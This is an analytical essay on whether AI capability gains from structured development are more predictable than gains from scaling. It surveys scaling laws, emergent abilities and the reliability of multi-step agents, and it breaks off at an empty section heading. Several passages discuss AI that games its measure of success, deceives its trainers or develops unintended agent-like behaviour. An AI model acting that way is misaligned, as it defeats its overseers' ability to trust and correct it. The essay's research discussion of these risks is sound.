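# Are capability gains from structured AI development more predictable than gains from scale?

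## What is being compared, and what "predictable" means

Developers improve AI systems in two broad ways. They can scale up by training a larger model on more data while keeping the method largely the same. They can also add structure by splitting a job among several parts, supervising the steps a system takes, or letting it learn from feedback as it acts.

A laboratory with the budget for one project next year could train a larger model or build a better system around the model it has. The question is which project's results would be more predictable. The answer matters for budgets and for safety. OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) says that having some sense of a model's abilities before training can improve decisions about alignment and deployment. No study appears to have applied the same forecasting test to both kinds of gain, so the evidence has to come from separate literatures.

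Many people care about the answer because of the "sharp left turn", a hypothesised rapid and broad gain in capability during which the methods that kept a system behaving as its developers wanted stop working. If gains from structure were easier to forecast than gains from scale, developers who relied on structure would have a better chance of predicting such a turn.

### Scaling and scaling laws

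Scaling means improving a model by using more parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the network), more training data or more training compute (the arithmetic that training uses up), with the recipe largely unchanged. Researchers usually follow its effect through the loss, a measure of how badly the model predicts held-out text. Lower is better. A scaling law is a fitted formula that relates loss or performance to compute, data or model size, and its general form is

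L(C) = L_inf + a·C^(-b)

C is the training compute, and L(C) is the loss of a model trained with that much compute. L_inf is the loss that would remain however much compute the developer used. According to *Scaling Laws for Linear Complexity Language Models* (2024), it is usually interpreted as reflecting the unpredictability of text itself. The constant a sets the size of the part of the loss above L_inf, and the exponent b sets how fast that part shrinks as compute increases.

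*Cerebras-GPT* (2023) gives values for these constants, based on a family of models with 111 million to 13 billion parameters. The floor is 0.5066, b is 0.0737, and a works out to about 47.7 with compute counted in single operations. For 10^21 operations, the formula gives a loss of about 1.86 nats per token (a token is a word or a piece of one, and a nat is a unit of information). For 10^22 it gives 1.65 and, extrapolated to 10^23, 1.47. Each tenfold increase in compute removes about 16% of the remaining loss above the floor, so the second increase lowers the loss by less than the first while adding ten times as much compute.

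A law in C alone takes for granted that the developer divides the compute sensibly between a bigger model and more text. The "Chinchilla" law keeps the two apart. With N for parameters and D for training tokens, *Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025) gives it as

L(N, D) = 406.4/N^0.34 + 410.7/D^0.28 + 1.69

Compute C is roughly proportional to model size N times the amount of text D. If N and D are chosen to minimise the loss at each level of compute, N grows as about C^0.45 and D as about C^0.55. Zhao (2026) works through the general case of this minimisation in *From Approximation to Emergence*. None of these constants is universal. Zhao treats a scaling law as an empirical regularity that holds while architecture, data mixture, tokenizer, optimizer and evaluation stay comparable, and that can break when one of them changes.

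The fit is also sensitive to the choice of formula. *On the origin of neural scaling laws* (2026) reports two fits to the same six published models, one with the floor and one without. Leaving out the floor changed the exponent by nearly a factor of two. Two curves can fit the same points closely and still predict different results for the next, larger model, which is the one the laboratory wants to know about.

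### Why loss is not capability

A capability is what a system can do on a defined task. The loss averages over every token of the test text, while a task score may depend on only a few tokens, all of which must be right.

A model's accuracy on each step of a task can rise smoothly with scale while its score on the whole task stays near zero for a long stretch and then climbs steeply. Suppose a task has ten independent steps and earns credit only when all ten are right. A model that gets each step right half the time completes the task about once in a thousand attempts. At 70% per step it succeeds 3% of the time, at 90% about 35%, and at 99% about 90%.

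Researchers call a capability emergent when performance is near chance in smaller models and rises abruptly in larger ones. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) relates the 2023 objection by Schaeffer and colleagues that many such jumps may come from applying all-or-nothing metrics to smooth underlying progress. This is a good point about what happens inside the model, but it helps forecasters less, because the user of a ten-step program needs all ten steps to work. To predict the score, forecasters would have to know the probability of success at each step and how the steps combine, and they can't get either from the training loss.

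A 2022 paper by Ganguli and colleagues, discussed in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026), contrasts the "predictability" of general improvement with the "surprise" of particular abilities. Researchers dispute how often such surprises occur. *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (Lourie, Hu and Cho, 2025) reports smooth, predictable improvement on only 18 of 46 tasks, whereas *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training* (2025) reports average errors under three percentage points for models trained with up to 6.7 times the compute of the models used to fit the predictions. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) calls current capabilities "jagged", meaning uneven across tasks, and counts this among the reasons they are hard to measure and predict.

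### Three kinds of structure

The alternative to scaling has no settled name. "Structured development" can serve as an umbrella term for three rather different ways of improving a system: designed parts, supervised steps and planned interaction.

Modular development builds a system from parts with separate jobs and defined interfaces. For example, Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, hands pieces of work to specialised subagents. *From Model Scaling to System Scaling* (Gu, 2026) describes each subagent as having its own instructions, permissions and window of text to work from.

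In process-based development, people build or train a system on human-understandable steps and supervise each step, rather than judging only the final results. For example, a trainer marks every line of a model's solution to a mathematics problem, not just the answer.

Interactive development improves a system through feedback from an environment, a checker or people, usually by reinforcement learning. For example, a model writes many attempts at a program, a checker runs the tests, and training makes attempts like the successful ones more likely.

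These practices may well differ in predictability. An engineer can test a module alone before connecting it, though the connection may fail in ways the separate test misses. Supervised steps keep a system close to methods that people already understand. Trial and error can turn up strategies nobody planned, which is much of its appeal and a reason to expect surprises. A result about one practice is therefore weak evidence about the other two.

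Much of the modular work goes into the harness: the software around a model that gives it tools, memory, prompts and a control loop. "Scaffold" is a near-synonym, although Hugging Face's *Harness, Scaffold, and the AI Agent Terms Worth Getting Right* draws a line between the two and keeps "harness" for the loop that calls the model, handles its tool calls and decides when to stop. Gu writes the performance of such a system over a task of length H as

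P_H = Φ(R, M, C, S, O, G)

where R is the quality of the base model's reasoning, M of its memory, C of the context it receives (not compute, as above), S of the routing of work to tools and subagents, O of the control loop, and G of the checks and permissions. On the page this resembles a scaling law. But Φ has no closed form, the factors overlap, and Gu offers the equation as a way of organising the subject, so nobody can put in numbers and read off a score. Gu's actual claim is that an engineer can change, switch off or measure each factor while the model stays the same. That is a real help in finding out why a system works. It is much less help in saying how well the next one will work.

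Structured systems are also easier to inspect, at least partly. According to AISafety.info, a site of introductory articles on AI safety, reasoning that passes through a scaffold usually takes the form of text or code that people can read, unlike the computation inside the network. The same article says some people expected scaffolding to improve rapidly and perhaps to produce human-level general intelligence by itself, but this had not happened. Being able to read parts of these systems did not make those forecasts accurate.

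Most real systems mix structure with scale. OpenAI trained GPT-4 first on a large body of text and then with reinforcement learning from human feedback. One can partly separate the contributions of these two stages, because OpenAI compared the model before and after the second stage and found equal average results on multiple-choice exams. The contributions are harder to separate in GPT-6 Astra, its 2026 successor, which OpenAI credits to pre-training, reinforcement learning and alignment work together. The non-profit ARC Prize tested Astra on ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar puzzle games that come without instructions. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that ARC Prize had expected AI systems to keep needing more moves than people do. In one harness, Astra needed fewer moves than the median human solver on 96% of levels. The forecast was wrong, but we can't tell whether scaling or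 structure made it wrong, because Astra contains so much of both.

A single network can also combine the two. In *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026) describe Steerling-8B, a language model with a built-in module that routes part of its computation through human-readable concepts. They fitted scaling laws to small versions and report that the prediction came within 0.11 nats of the full model's loss. This is the developers' own figure, and the accuracy is only fair. On the Cerebras curve, 0.11 nats is about half the reduction in loss from a tenfold increase in compute, though losses on different data are only loosely comparable. Still, the result suggests that scaling laws can work for a model with a designed part.

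### Four meanings of "predictable"

People who call progress predictable may mean that the results form a smooth curve in hindsight, that someone forecast them accurately, that someone correctly picked the better option, or that someone can explain the gain. Any of these can be true without the others.

Smoothness in hindsight is the easiest to obtain, since the analyst can choose the formula after seeing the points. A backtest is stricter. In *Pretraining Scaling Laws for Generative Evaluations of Language Models* (2025), researchers set aside the result for Pythia-12B and tried to predict it from models trained with less compute. The predictions were useful when the fit included models within about a hundredfold of Pythia-12B's compute, and unreliable when it included only smaller ones. However, Pythia-12B's result already existed when the researchers chose their method.

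Predictability in the strict sense is how closely forecasts made before a system is built or tested match the measured results. GPT-4 is the standard example. Shortly after the training run began, OpenAI predicted the model's final loss from models trained with at most a ten-thousandth of the compute, and it reports high accuracy. Before training finished, it also registered predictions for HumanEval, a set of Python programming problems. These were mostly accurate, and the main miss was on the easiest group of problems. But the method needs problems that the smaller models solve at least occasionally, and OpenAI left out the 15 hardest, where a wholly new ability would be most likely to appear. Outsiders cannot check much of this because OpenAI withheld the model's size and training compute.

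A forecaster should also state how confident they are in the forecast. Forecasts are calibrated when the stated confidence matches how often they are right. For example, 80% intervals should contain about 80% of outcomes. Establishing calibration requires a series of forecasts, including the misses, rather than one close forecast.

For many decisions a correct ranking is enough. *DataDecide* (2025) tested whether small models can show which of several bodies of training text will produce the better large model. Simply ranking the small models' results did as well, for the compute spent, as any of eight scaling-law methods. The laboratory learns which text to buy and does not learn how good the model will be. Harnesses offer a similar case. ARC Prize ran Astra both in a plain harness and in one that preserves the model's reasoning between requests and condenses long histories. The richer harness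 won at all six settings of reasoning effort, by 36 percentage points at the highest setting and by 80 at "low". Anyone who had bet on it would have been right six times and badly informed about the margin. (Its scores were all close to 100%, so the margin varied mostly because the plain harness's scores did.)

Explaining a gain means identifying what produced it, which researchers can do without having forecast it. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes how researchers, puzzled by the low scores of an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, looked through its games. They found that the official harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every move and dropped the oldest moves as the record grew. When they kept the reasoning and summarised the history instead, the same model's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%. The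 account is OpenAI's own, and the company had an interest in a better score, but the mechanism is clear and others can test it by changing the settings back. The post includes no advance estimate of how large the gain would be.

GPT-4's loss is the reverse case. It was forecast well but is poorly explained, since a fitted power law, as Zhao notes, does not by itself identify a mechanism. The two cases do not settle whether gains from structure are more predictable than gains from scale, because one quantity is a loss and the other a puzzle score, and nobody has shown that OpenAI could have predicted a larger model's puzzle score. They do leave open the possibility that gains from structure are easier to explain than gains from scale but harder to forecast. That might satisfy an engineer repairing a system, but not a laboratory that wants warning of a sudden jump in capability.

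## The arguments for and against structure

The main arguments for structured development come from people worried about safety, who want systems whose workings humans can follow and correct. Most of their claims are about that goal, and few are about forecasting.

### Supervising steps instead of results

Andreas Stuhlmüller and Jungwon Byun argued for process-based development in 2022 on behalf of Ought, a non-profit that was building an AI research assistant. They place AI systems on a spectrum from this approach to training only on final results, which leaves a system to work out how to reach them.

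Question-answering systems can fall anywhere on this spectrum. A developer can train one network to turn questions directly into answers, or train separate networks to write search queries, select relevant passages and condense them, each from human examples of that task. OpenAI's WebGPT falls in between because it keeps these steps but learns how to search from ratings of the final answer.

A system with separate parts is not necessarily at the process end. MuZero, DeepMind's game-playing program, contains three networks. The first turns observations into an internal state, the second predicts how an action will change that state, and the third estimates how good the state is and what to do next. DeepMind trained all three together to maximise reward, so although the second network looks like a model of the world, the internal state need not match anything a person would recognise. There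 is therefore no standard for testing the second network alone.

Stuhlmüller and Byun claim two advantages for supervising the process. It can work on tasks whose results arrive too late to train on, such as predicting the long-term consequences of a vaccine. It also gives a system less opportunity to game the measure of success, and they fear such gaming could end in catastrophe once systems are capable enough. These are claims about usefulness and safety, and neither helps a laboratory predict how well its next system will score.

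"Supervise Process, not Outcomes" comes closest to a forecasting claim in an analogy with the James Webb Space Telescope. According to the paper, engineers expected the telescope to work because it was made of well-understood modules and its deployment followed a well-understood plan. They did not need a long record of similar telescopes. A laboratory building a new kind of AI system would like the same kind of confidence. But engineers can test each part of a telescope against its specification, and there is no specification for a language model that judges whether a medical trial has a low risk of bias. Dividing up the task defines what the model should do, but its developers still have to try it to find out which trials it judges well and which it judges badly.

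Ivan Vendrov, an AI researcher, doubted that process-based systems stay easy to reason about as they grow. He expected to predict the behaviour and failures of a system optimised for a known outcome in a known environment better than those of an equally capable program with thousands of hand-written lines. He also thought developers could more easily generate inputs that break the optimised system, and guard against them. He would therefore consider using scarce human supervision to specify the outcome better.

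This is a fair objection to anyone who thinks that a system is readable if its parts are. But Vendrov is talking about predicting what an existing system will do. If we know that a chess program was trained to win, we can predict what it will try to do, but we know very little about how strong it will be. His argument also depends on the environment staying familiar. A commenter on Ought's essay pointed out that a system optimised only for outcomes may behave differently when conditions differ from those in training, and that its maintainers would have no insight into the process that could warn them.

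### The pull of end-to-end training

Stuhlmüller and Byun concede that developers could almost always improve a structured system on any one measure by training its parts together for the final result. Each part then adapts to the others and gradually loses its separate meaning. Tests of the separate parts no longer describe the system, which is a serious problem for forecasters.

They suggest that advanced process-based systems might protect their own structure. If one component proposed a change that raised the score but blurred the components' roles, another would reject it. They admit that this works only within individual systems, and only if clear roles can be distinguished fairly sharply from unclear ones. The commenter who replied to them asked why anyone maintaining such a system would include this rule, given the pressure to improve results. The commenter thought that saving money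 was a more promising reason for systems to be modular. A robot arm could combine a general vision network with a general action network, and many other products could share the cost of training both.

History partly supports the pessimists. Sutton (2019), in *The Bitter Lesson*, argues from 70 years of AI research that general methods that use computation eventually win by a large margin. Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, attributes this to the falling cost of computation. Researchers who treat their computing power as fixed have little besides human knowledge to improve a system with, and building in that knowledge helps for a while. But over slightly longer than a typical research project, far more computation becomes available. In a passage quoted in the notes *The bitter lesson of AI research*, Sutton advises developers to build in only "meta-methods" that can discover the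 complexity of the world. Stuhlmüller and Byun accept much of this history. They write that end-to-end systems replaced more structured ones in computer vision and language processing, and that the structured systems are now much worse on standard benchmarks.

Sutton's bitter lesson implies that forecasts of gains from structure soon go out of date. A module that adds ten points to the score of today's model may add nothing to the next one. But the lesson doesn't show that gains from scale are easy to predict, because it is only a forecast of which approach will win, not of when or by how much. It also counts against some kinds of structure more than others. Modular and process-based development depend on human ideas about how to divide a task. Interactive development uses reinforcement learning, a general method that can make use of more computation, so the lesson is, if anything, an argument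 for it.

### Agents made of understandable parts

In 2023 the alignment researcher Paul Christiano argued that language model agents are an unusually safe way to build powerful AI. He meant systems that repeatedly call a language model, giving it tasks humans understand and passing on the results in forms humans can read. Such an agent pursues a goal through individual steps that a person would rate highly, so its developers don't have to reduce the goal to a number that the system might learn to game.

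He also argued that better agents let developers reach a given level of capability with weaker models. He thinks more complex models are more likely to deceive their trainers when optimised end to end, so a weak model inside a good agent would be safer than a strong model with equal abilities. This argument compares systems at a fixed level of capability, so it does not help predict what level a particular agent will reach. Forecasters also have to track the agent as well as the model, because the model's strength is no longer a good guide to the system's.

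Christiano's "overhang" argument is about whether progress comes gradually or in jumps. In 2023 companies were investing billions of dollars in scaling language models. If they invested only millions in agents, and agent design mattered a lot, many cheap improvements would be left unmade. Someone could later make many of them at once, and capability would jump without any new model. Christiano inferred that work on agents today might slow progress later by making some of these improvements early. He guessed that speeding AI up by one day in this way would slow it by half a day later, though he had sympathy for estimates anywhere from zero to 0.9 days. He also guessed that an extra day when systems are very powerful is worth about two days now. On those numbers the benefit equals the loss, which helps explain why he called himself ambivalent.

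The overhang weakens the case that gains from structure are easier to forecast. Gains from agent design would come gradually if investment were steady, but they could come suddenly after a period of neglect, and it is hard to know how large the overhang is until somebody starts to use it. In a small example of this, OpenAI improved its result on ARC-AGI-3 by changing two harness settings. The model already had the ability, but the ordinary test had not shown it.

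Oliver Habryka, who runs an online forum on AI safety, replied that Christiano had described only one way of building agents, and probably not the one that would win. He expected the fastest route to be more end-to-end reinforcement learning in complicated environments, which would leave agents hard to audit. He knew of hardly any task on which splitting the work among sub-processes beat a good prompt. Another participant mentioned Voyager, a Minecraft-playing agent that performed worse when researchers removed parts of its scaffold. Habryka accepted it as a good example, but thought that if OpenAI took the problem seriously, it would rely mostly on reinforcement learning and the scaffold would matter little to overall performance.

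Habryka was right that reinforcement learning would grow. A speaker at the 2025 World's Fair, a conference run by AI Engineer, said OpenAI was shifting towards more reinforcement learning and gave the example of o3, a model that used tools inside ChatGPT. GPT-6 Astra was also trained with reinforcement learning. But this training has not replaced visible decomposition. RLHF Book's *Basics of LLM Tool Use and The Road to Today’s Agents*, a lecture outline, covers harnesses and large-scale training in tool use together, and shows a coding agent reading files, editing them and running tests as separate actions. Claude Code's subagents are another example of visible decomposition. So developers have trained models, partly end to end, to work through interfaces that people designed. The scaffold has also mattered more than Habryka expected, at least on ARC-AGI-3.

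Christiano's predictions did no better overall. He offered to bet that the gaps between a model's immediate answers, its written-out reasoning and its performance with tools would widen, which fits what happened. He also guessed that end-to-end optimisation would make at most a marginal difference, which now looks wrong. Both men knew the field well, yet they disagreed about which kind of structure would produce the gains. A forecaster in 2023 would have had to settle that question before estimating how large any of the gains would be.

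### General intelligence as a collection of services

*Reframing Superintelligence* (Drexler, 2019), a report for Oxford University's Future of Humanity Institute, presents the most elaborate version of the modular argument. It describes a future of "comprehensive AI services", in which each service performs a bounded task, such as translation or engineering design, and may call on narrower services to do so. The services are generally intelligent as a collection, which includes services for developing new ones. No single system needs to have every ability or to rewrite itself.

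Two of Drexler's points bear on prediction. He separates a system's development from its use, so that the finished product is stable and developers can test it extensively before release. An agent that kept changing itself in use would soon differ from the one they had tested. He also proposes pooling experience from many copies. If a developer has N self-driving cars on the road and promptly corrects each new kind of error in all of them, any given car has at most about a 1/N chance of being the one to meet that error. This is a good reason to expect a widely used service to become reliable, but it does not help a laboratory predict the first version's score.

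Drexler thought that AI services would increasingly automate AI research and that capabilities might therefore advance surprisingly fast, so he did not expect progress to be easy to predict. He also warned that connected services could develop unintended, agent-like behaviour that none of them showed alone, and he called for more study of how to avoid it. Testing each service separately would not detect this behaviour.

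His forecast of the structure was partly right. In 2019 he thought it implausible that the best approach would be to train one system for both witty conversation and skilful driving, and he expected broad abilities to come from combining focused ones. Four years later, in *Reframing Superintelligence + LLMs + 4 years*, he wrote that he had envisioned specialised systems, but that language models could translate, summarise, converse and write code with one technology. He conceded that this "significantly (but not decisively)" undercut his argument that a single general agent would be more complex to build than a set of services. He still thought the services model fitted reality quite well, because developers adapt general models to particular roles and combine them with tools.

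*Updating Drexler's CAIS model* (2023) uses invented prices to explain why this change matters. If automating each task cost $1 trillion, companies would automate the economy slowly, starting with the most profitable tasks. If instead a general model cost $999 billion and adapting it to each task cost another $1 billion, the first task would still cost $1 trillion, but the first ten together would cost about $1.01 trillion instead of $10 trillion. Progress would then come in one large lump, even though the resulting economy would be full of separate, specialised services. An observer who saw only the services might credit their design with gains that came mostly from the shared model.

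According to the same critique, if all the parts of a system descend from one model, a fault in that model may reappear in all of them. How much this matters depends on how the parts fit together.

### The arithmetic of composed steps

Structure ought to help with what training loss leaves out: how often each step succeeds and how the steps combine. Developers who have divided a task into modules can test each module, and they designed the connections themselves. If all n steps must succeed, and each does so independently with probability p, the whole task succeeds with probability

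S = p^n

With ten steps, a reliability of 0.95 per step gives 0.60 overall.

Developers never know p exactly, however. Suppose their tests put it between 0.93 and 0.97, which seems precise enough for a single step. Over ten steps the forecast runs from 0.48 to 0.74. For small errors the rule is

ΔS/S ≈ n·Δp/p

so a proportional error in p becomes about n times as large in S. With fifty steps, the same range for p gives an overall success rate anywhere from 3% to 22%. As the summary of the AI Engineer talk puts it, every additional interaction creates another opportunity for a mistake. It also makes any mistake in the estimate of p more expensive.

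These ranges assume that one estimate of p serves for every step, as it might when the same model performs them all, so an overestimate at one step is an overestimate at all ten. A better forecasting argument for modules than the telescope is that errors in separate estimates can partly cancel. Suppose ten different modules each have a true reliability near 0.95, and developers estimate each one separately, to within 0.02. If the errors are unrelated, some estimates will be too high and some too low. The proportional error in S then grows with the square root of n instead of with n, and the forecast narrows to roughly 0.56 to 0.64.

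Testing a system's parts still takes a lot of work. To measure a step's reliability of 0.95 to within 0.02, with 95% confidence, developers need about 460 trials of that step. Running the finished ten-step system 57 times would take a similar amount of work and give an interval about as wide as 0.48 to 0.74. The advantage of testing the parts is that developers can estimate the system's reliability before they build it.

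A checker changes the picture. Let c be the probability that it catches a failed step, and r the probability that a second attempt then succeeds. If the checker never rejects good work, and the system retries once, the reliability of each step rises to

p' = p + (1 − p)·c·r

and the whole task succeeds with probability p' multiplied by itself n times. For ten steps this gives the following results.

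| Arrangement | Overall success if p = 0.95 | Overall success if p is between 0.93 and 0.97 |
|---|---|---|
| No checker | 0.60 | 0.48–0.74 |
| Checker catches 80% of errors; the retry is as reliable as a first attempt | 0.89 | 0.83–0.93 |
| The same, but the checker catches somewhere between 50% and 95% of errors | 0.77–0.95 | 0.68–0.98 |
| Checker catches 80% of errors; the retry succeeds only 20% of the time | 0.65 | 0.55–0.77 |

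A checker of known quality improves the system and narrows the forecast, because it removes much of the effect of not knowing p. If developers are unsure how good the checker is, the system will probably still improve, but the forecast will be about as wide as it was without the checker. Forecasts should therefore be narrower for tasks such as programming, where tests can catch many errors and developers can measure how many the tests miss.

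The last row shows one effect of correlated errors. A second attempt at a step will probably succeed if the first failed through bad luck, but if the model lacks some piece of knowledge, it is likely to fail in the same way again, and most of the benefit of retrying disappears. Correlated errors also weaken voting. If three copies each get a step right 95% of the time and their errors are independent, a majority vote will be right more than 99% of the time, but three copies that always make the same mistakes are no better than one. Developers should expect some correlated errors if the worker, the checker and the voters are all versions of one base model.

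In a chain without checks, correlation has the opposite effect and makes the forecast too low. Suppose that 90% of the jobs given to a ten-step chain are easy, with a reliability of 0.99 per step, and 10% are hard, with a reliability of 0.59. The average per step is still 0.95, but the failures are concentrated in the hard jobs, so the system completes about 81% of all jobs instead of the 60% that the simple formula predicts. Developers who knew the exact average reliability but assumed independence would be wrong by 21 percentage points. Correlated errors can therefore make a forecast from parts too high or too low, depending on whether the design relies on checks and second attempts.

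### What a forecast from parts takes for granted

To forecast a system's success rate from tests of its modules, developers need the modules to behave in the assembled system as they did in those tests. They often won't, because each module receives the previous one's output, including small errors that the test cases may have lacked. If this lowers reliability from 0.95 to 0.90 per step, a ten-step system will have a success rate of 0.35 instead of the forecast 0.60. Developers also need to know which failures occur together and how many errors the checkers miss, and they can't learn this by testing each module separately.

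The structure must then stay the same long enough for the forecast to be useful. Replacing the base model can change the reliability of every step at once, and training the parts together can make the old tests irrelevant. Both are normal ways of improving a system. For the field as a whole, a smooth trend also requires reasonably steady investment in structure. Otherwise, the gains from the backlog Christiano describes may come all at once.

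Predicting loss with a scaling law requires fewer assumptions, mainly that the training recipe and the test stay comparable. But a laboratory that wants to predict a larger model's success on a ten-step task must also account for the individual steps and how they combine, and it has fewer places to measure them. Modular development has an advantage here if developers test the connections between parts as well as the parts themselves. Supervising each step also helps by setting a standard for it, although developers can't tell from the standard alone how often the system will meet it.

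This forecasting method fits interactive development least well, because developers may have no list of steps to test and multiply until training has produced a strategy. They can still measure how performance changes during smaller training runs and extend the curve, as forecasters of scaling do.

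## Training experiments on scale

Since 2020, researchers have used small models to predict the loss of large ones well, but they have had mixed success predicting scores on particular tasks.

### Forecasting loss

Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, trained transformers, the type of network behind most current language models, with between 768 and 1.5 billion parameters. They found that loss fell as a power law in model size, in the amount of text and in compute, as long as the other two were not holding the model back. Where size was the limit, the law was

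L(N) = (N_c/N)^0.076

with N_c a constant, so doubling the parameters multiplied the loss by about 0.95. The shape of the network hardly mattered: a model with 6 very wide layers came within 3% of the loss of one with 48 narrower layers. Kaplan and colleagues could also roughly predict a run's later loss from the early part of its training curve.

Kaplan and colleagues' advice on how to use compute held up less well. For a tenfold increase in compute, they recommended a model 5.5 times as large and only 1.8 times as much text. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained more than 400 models at DeepMind and concluded that both should grow about equally, to roughly 3.2 times their previous size. They traced part of the disagreement to the learning rate, which sets how far each training step moves the parameters. Developers usually lower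 it gradually towards the end of a run. Kaplan and colleagues had used one schedule for every run, and they estimated how a model would do with less text from its loss partway through a long run, before the learning rate had come down. A run planned to stop at that point would have reached a lower loss. The problem was not visible in the curves, which were still smooth.

Hoffmann and colleagues tested their advice by training Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters, on 1.4 trillion tokens. They used the same compute as DeepMind's earlier Gopher, which had 280 billion parameters and was trained on less text. Chinchilla did better on a large range of tasks. It scored 67.5% on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering 57 subjects, more than 7 points above Gopher. Before training, they had predicted which model would be better, but not either model's score. The best size was also uncertain,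 since one of their three analyses put it at 40 billion parameters.

The Chinchilla formula itself describes existing results better than it forecasts new ones. Li and Maddison (2026), in *Predicting Large Model Test Losses with a Noisy Quadratic System*, went back to the original runs. When they fitted the formula to all of them, it matched well. When they fitted it only to the cheaper runs and compared it with runs that used up to 50 times as much compute, its predictions got worse, and they deteriorated further as the gap widened. Li and Maddison propose a formula with four parts:

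L = E_irr + E_app(N) + E_bias(N, K) + E_var(N, B, K)

N is again the number of parameters, B is the batch size (the amount of text the model processes before each update), and K is the number of updates. E_irr is the floor on loss, and E_app is the loss that remains because a model of size N is too small to capture everything. E_bias is the loss from what the model has yet to learn after K updates, and E_var is the loss from the noise of basing each update on a limited batch. The Chinchilla formula has no counterpart to E_var. In backtests against larger runs that already existed, with models of up to 2 billion parameters, the new formula predicted loss better than Chinchilla's at up to 1,000 times the compute of the runs used to fit it.

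OpenAI forecast GPT-4's loss before the result was known, extrapolating across a factor of 10,000 in compute. Its problem was also easier in some ways. A major aim of the project was to build training methods that behave the same way at every scale, and OpenAI trained the small models by the same method as the large one. It needed only one curve, of loss against compute, whereas Li and Maddison were trying to predict results for many combinations of model size, batch size and training length. OpenAI chose to forecast loss on its own unpublished code partly because that measure is less noisy than others.

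### Abilities that appeared abruptly

Loss fell smoothly as models grew, but scores on some tasks did not improve smoothly. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) collected dozens of these "emergent abilities" from earlier work. On a test of simple arithmetic, GPT-3 models scored close to zero until they reached 13 billion parameters and about 2×10^22 operations of training. LaMDA, a Google model, needed 68 billion parameters and about 10^23 operations. Predicting one model family's threshold from the other's would therefore have been wrong by a factor of four or five in compute.

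Developers have also misjudged whether an ability would appear at any scale. Word in Context tests whether a model can tell if a word has the same meaning in two sentences, and the largest GPT-3 model did no better than guessing. Its developers suggested that the architecture or training objective might be responsible, and proposed training a model of similar size that could process text in both directions. Google's PaLM, with 540 billion parameters, later scored above chance while still processing text in one direction.

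Some of the examples Wei and colleagues collected are methods of adding structure. In chain-of-thought prompting, a model writes out intermediate steps before it answers. This beat ordinary prompting only in models trained with about 10^23 operations or more. Training on written instructions reduced the performance of models with 8 billion parameters or fewer and improved a model with 68 billion, although another team soon made a similar method work in smaller models of a different design. The gain from structure can therefore depend on scale, and a laboratory that tried either method only on a small model could have wrongly concluded that it was useless or harmful.

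*Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* (2025) quotes a passage in which Schaeffer and colleagues apply their 2023 objection to nonlinear metrics in general, not just all-or-nothing ones. When they replotted results with continuous measures, most jumps became smooth curves, though they accepted that some might be genuine.

Wei and colleagues had already checked six of their tasks in a similar way. The models' loss on the correct answers improved with scale while their scores stayed close to chance, but this improvement did not predict the scale at which the scores would start to rise. Scores also jumped on classification tasks, where a model only has to pick one answer and partial credit is not an issue.

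In *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024) compared models by loss instead of size. Models with the same training text, tokenizer and architecture had equal scores when they had equal loss, whether they had reached that loss through more parameters or more training. On certain tasks, performance jumped only after the loss fell below a threshold, even on continuous metrics. Because loss is predictable, knowing the threshold would help a forecaster, but forecasters can't locate it from models that have not yet reached it.

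*Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?* (2024) traces another difficulty in predicting multiple-choice scores to the probabilities that models give to wrong answers. Suppose a model chooses correctly because it gives the right answer a probability of 20% and each of three wrong answers 10%, with the rest going to text that isn't an answer. A larger model gives the right answer 30% but one of the wrong answers 35%, so it gets the question wrong even though it has become better at predicting the right answer. To forecast the score, researchers have to forecast the probabilities of all four answers.

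OpenAI's coding forecast for GPT-4 avoided some of these problems through its choice of metric. The company used the average logarithm of the pass rate, and found that across its smaller models it approximately followed

−E[log(pass rate)] = a·C^(−b)

where a and b are positive constants and E is an average over problems. If a model used to solve a problem once in 1,000 attempts and now solves it once in 100, this measure records clear progress, while an ordinary test would probably record two failures. OpenAI sorted the problems into six groups by how well the smaller models did on them, and extrapolated from models with at most a thousandth of GPT-4's compute. *Pretraining Scaling Laws for Generative Evaluations of Language Models* develops the same idea by adding a floor to the formula and counting success in any of several attempts. The number of attempts affects how predictable the curve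 is, so researchers can choose one that suits forecasting. A user who needs the first attempt to work may not care about that curve.

OpenAI also gave an example of a trend that reversed. In a task called hindsight neglect, a model has to judge whether a bet was sensible given the odds, regardless of how it turned out. Earlier models had become worse at this as they grew, so extending the trend would have led to the prediction that GPT-4 would do badly, but it did well.

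### How often task scores follow a simple curve

Examples of success and failure don't show how common each is. Lourie and colleagues tried to find out by going through 46 tasks from a 2024 project by Gadre and colleagues, who had trained models of different sizes on several bodies of text. The formula they checked was

y = a·exp(c·x) + b

where y is the score on a task and x is the model's loss on held-out text. If it fits, the points lie on a straight line once the researcher has transformed the loss, and extending the line gives a forecast for a better model.

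The formula fitted only the 18 tasks mentioned earlier, or 39% of the total. On some of the others, larger models did worse ("inverse" scaling) or scores changed direction as scale increased ("nonmonotonic"). Some results were too noisy to extrapolate, and some showed no trend. On the remaining tasks, scores stayed flat and then climbed along an S-shaped curve, which Lourie and colleagues call "breakthrough" scaling. An analyst can fit such a curve after the climb has happened, but can infer little from the flat part about when the climb will begin or how high it will go.

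Lourie and colleagues judged each curve with all the points in view, so the 39% doesn't measure how often forecasts would succeed. A forecaster who saw only the smaller models might have extended some of the 18 curves badly. But the figure may also make some tasks look less predictable than they are. BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, showed no trend in a second collection of models because their losses covered too narrow a range. A trend was visible in the Gadre results, where the range was wider. Some of the other irregular tasks might also look more regular over a wider range. Lourie and colleagues say only that these laws are unreliable under current practice and that better methods of measuring and fitting may help.

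### Two newer ways to forecast scores

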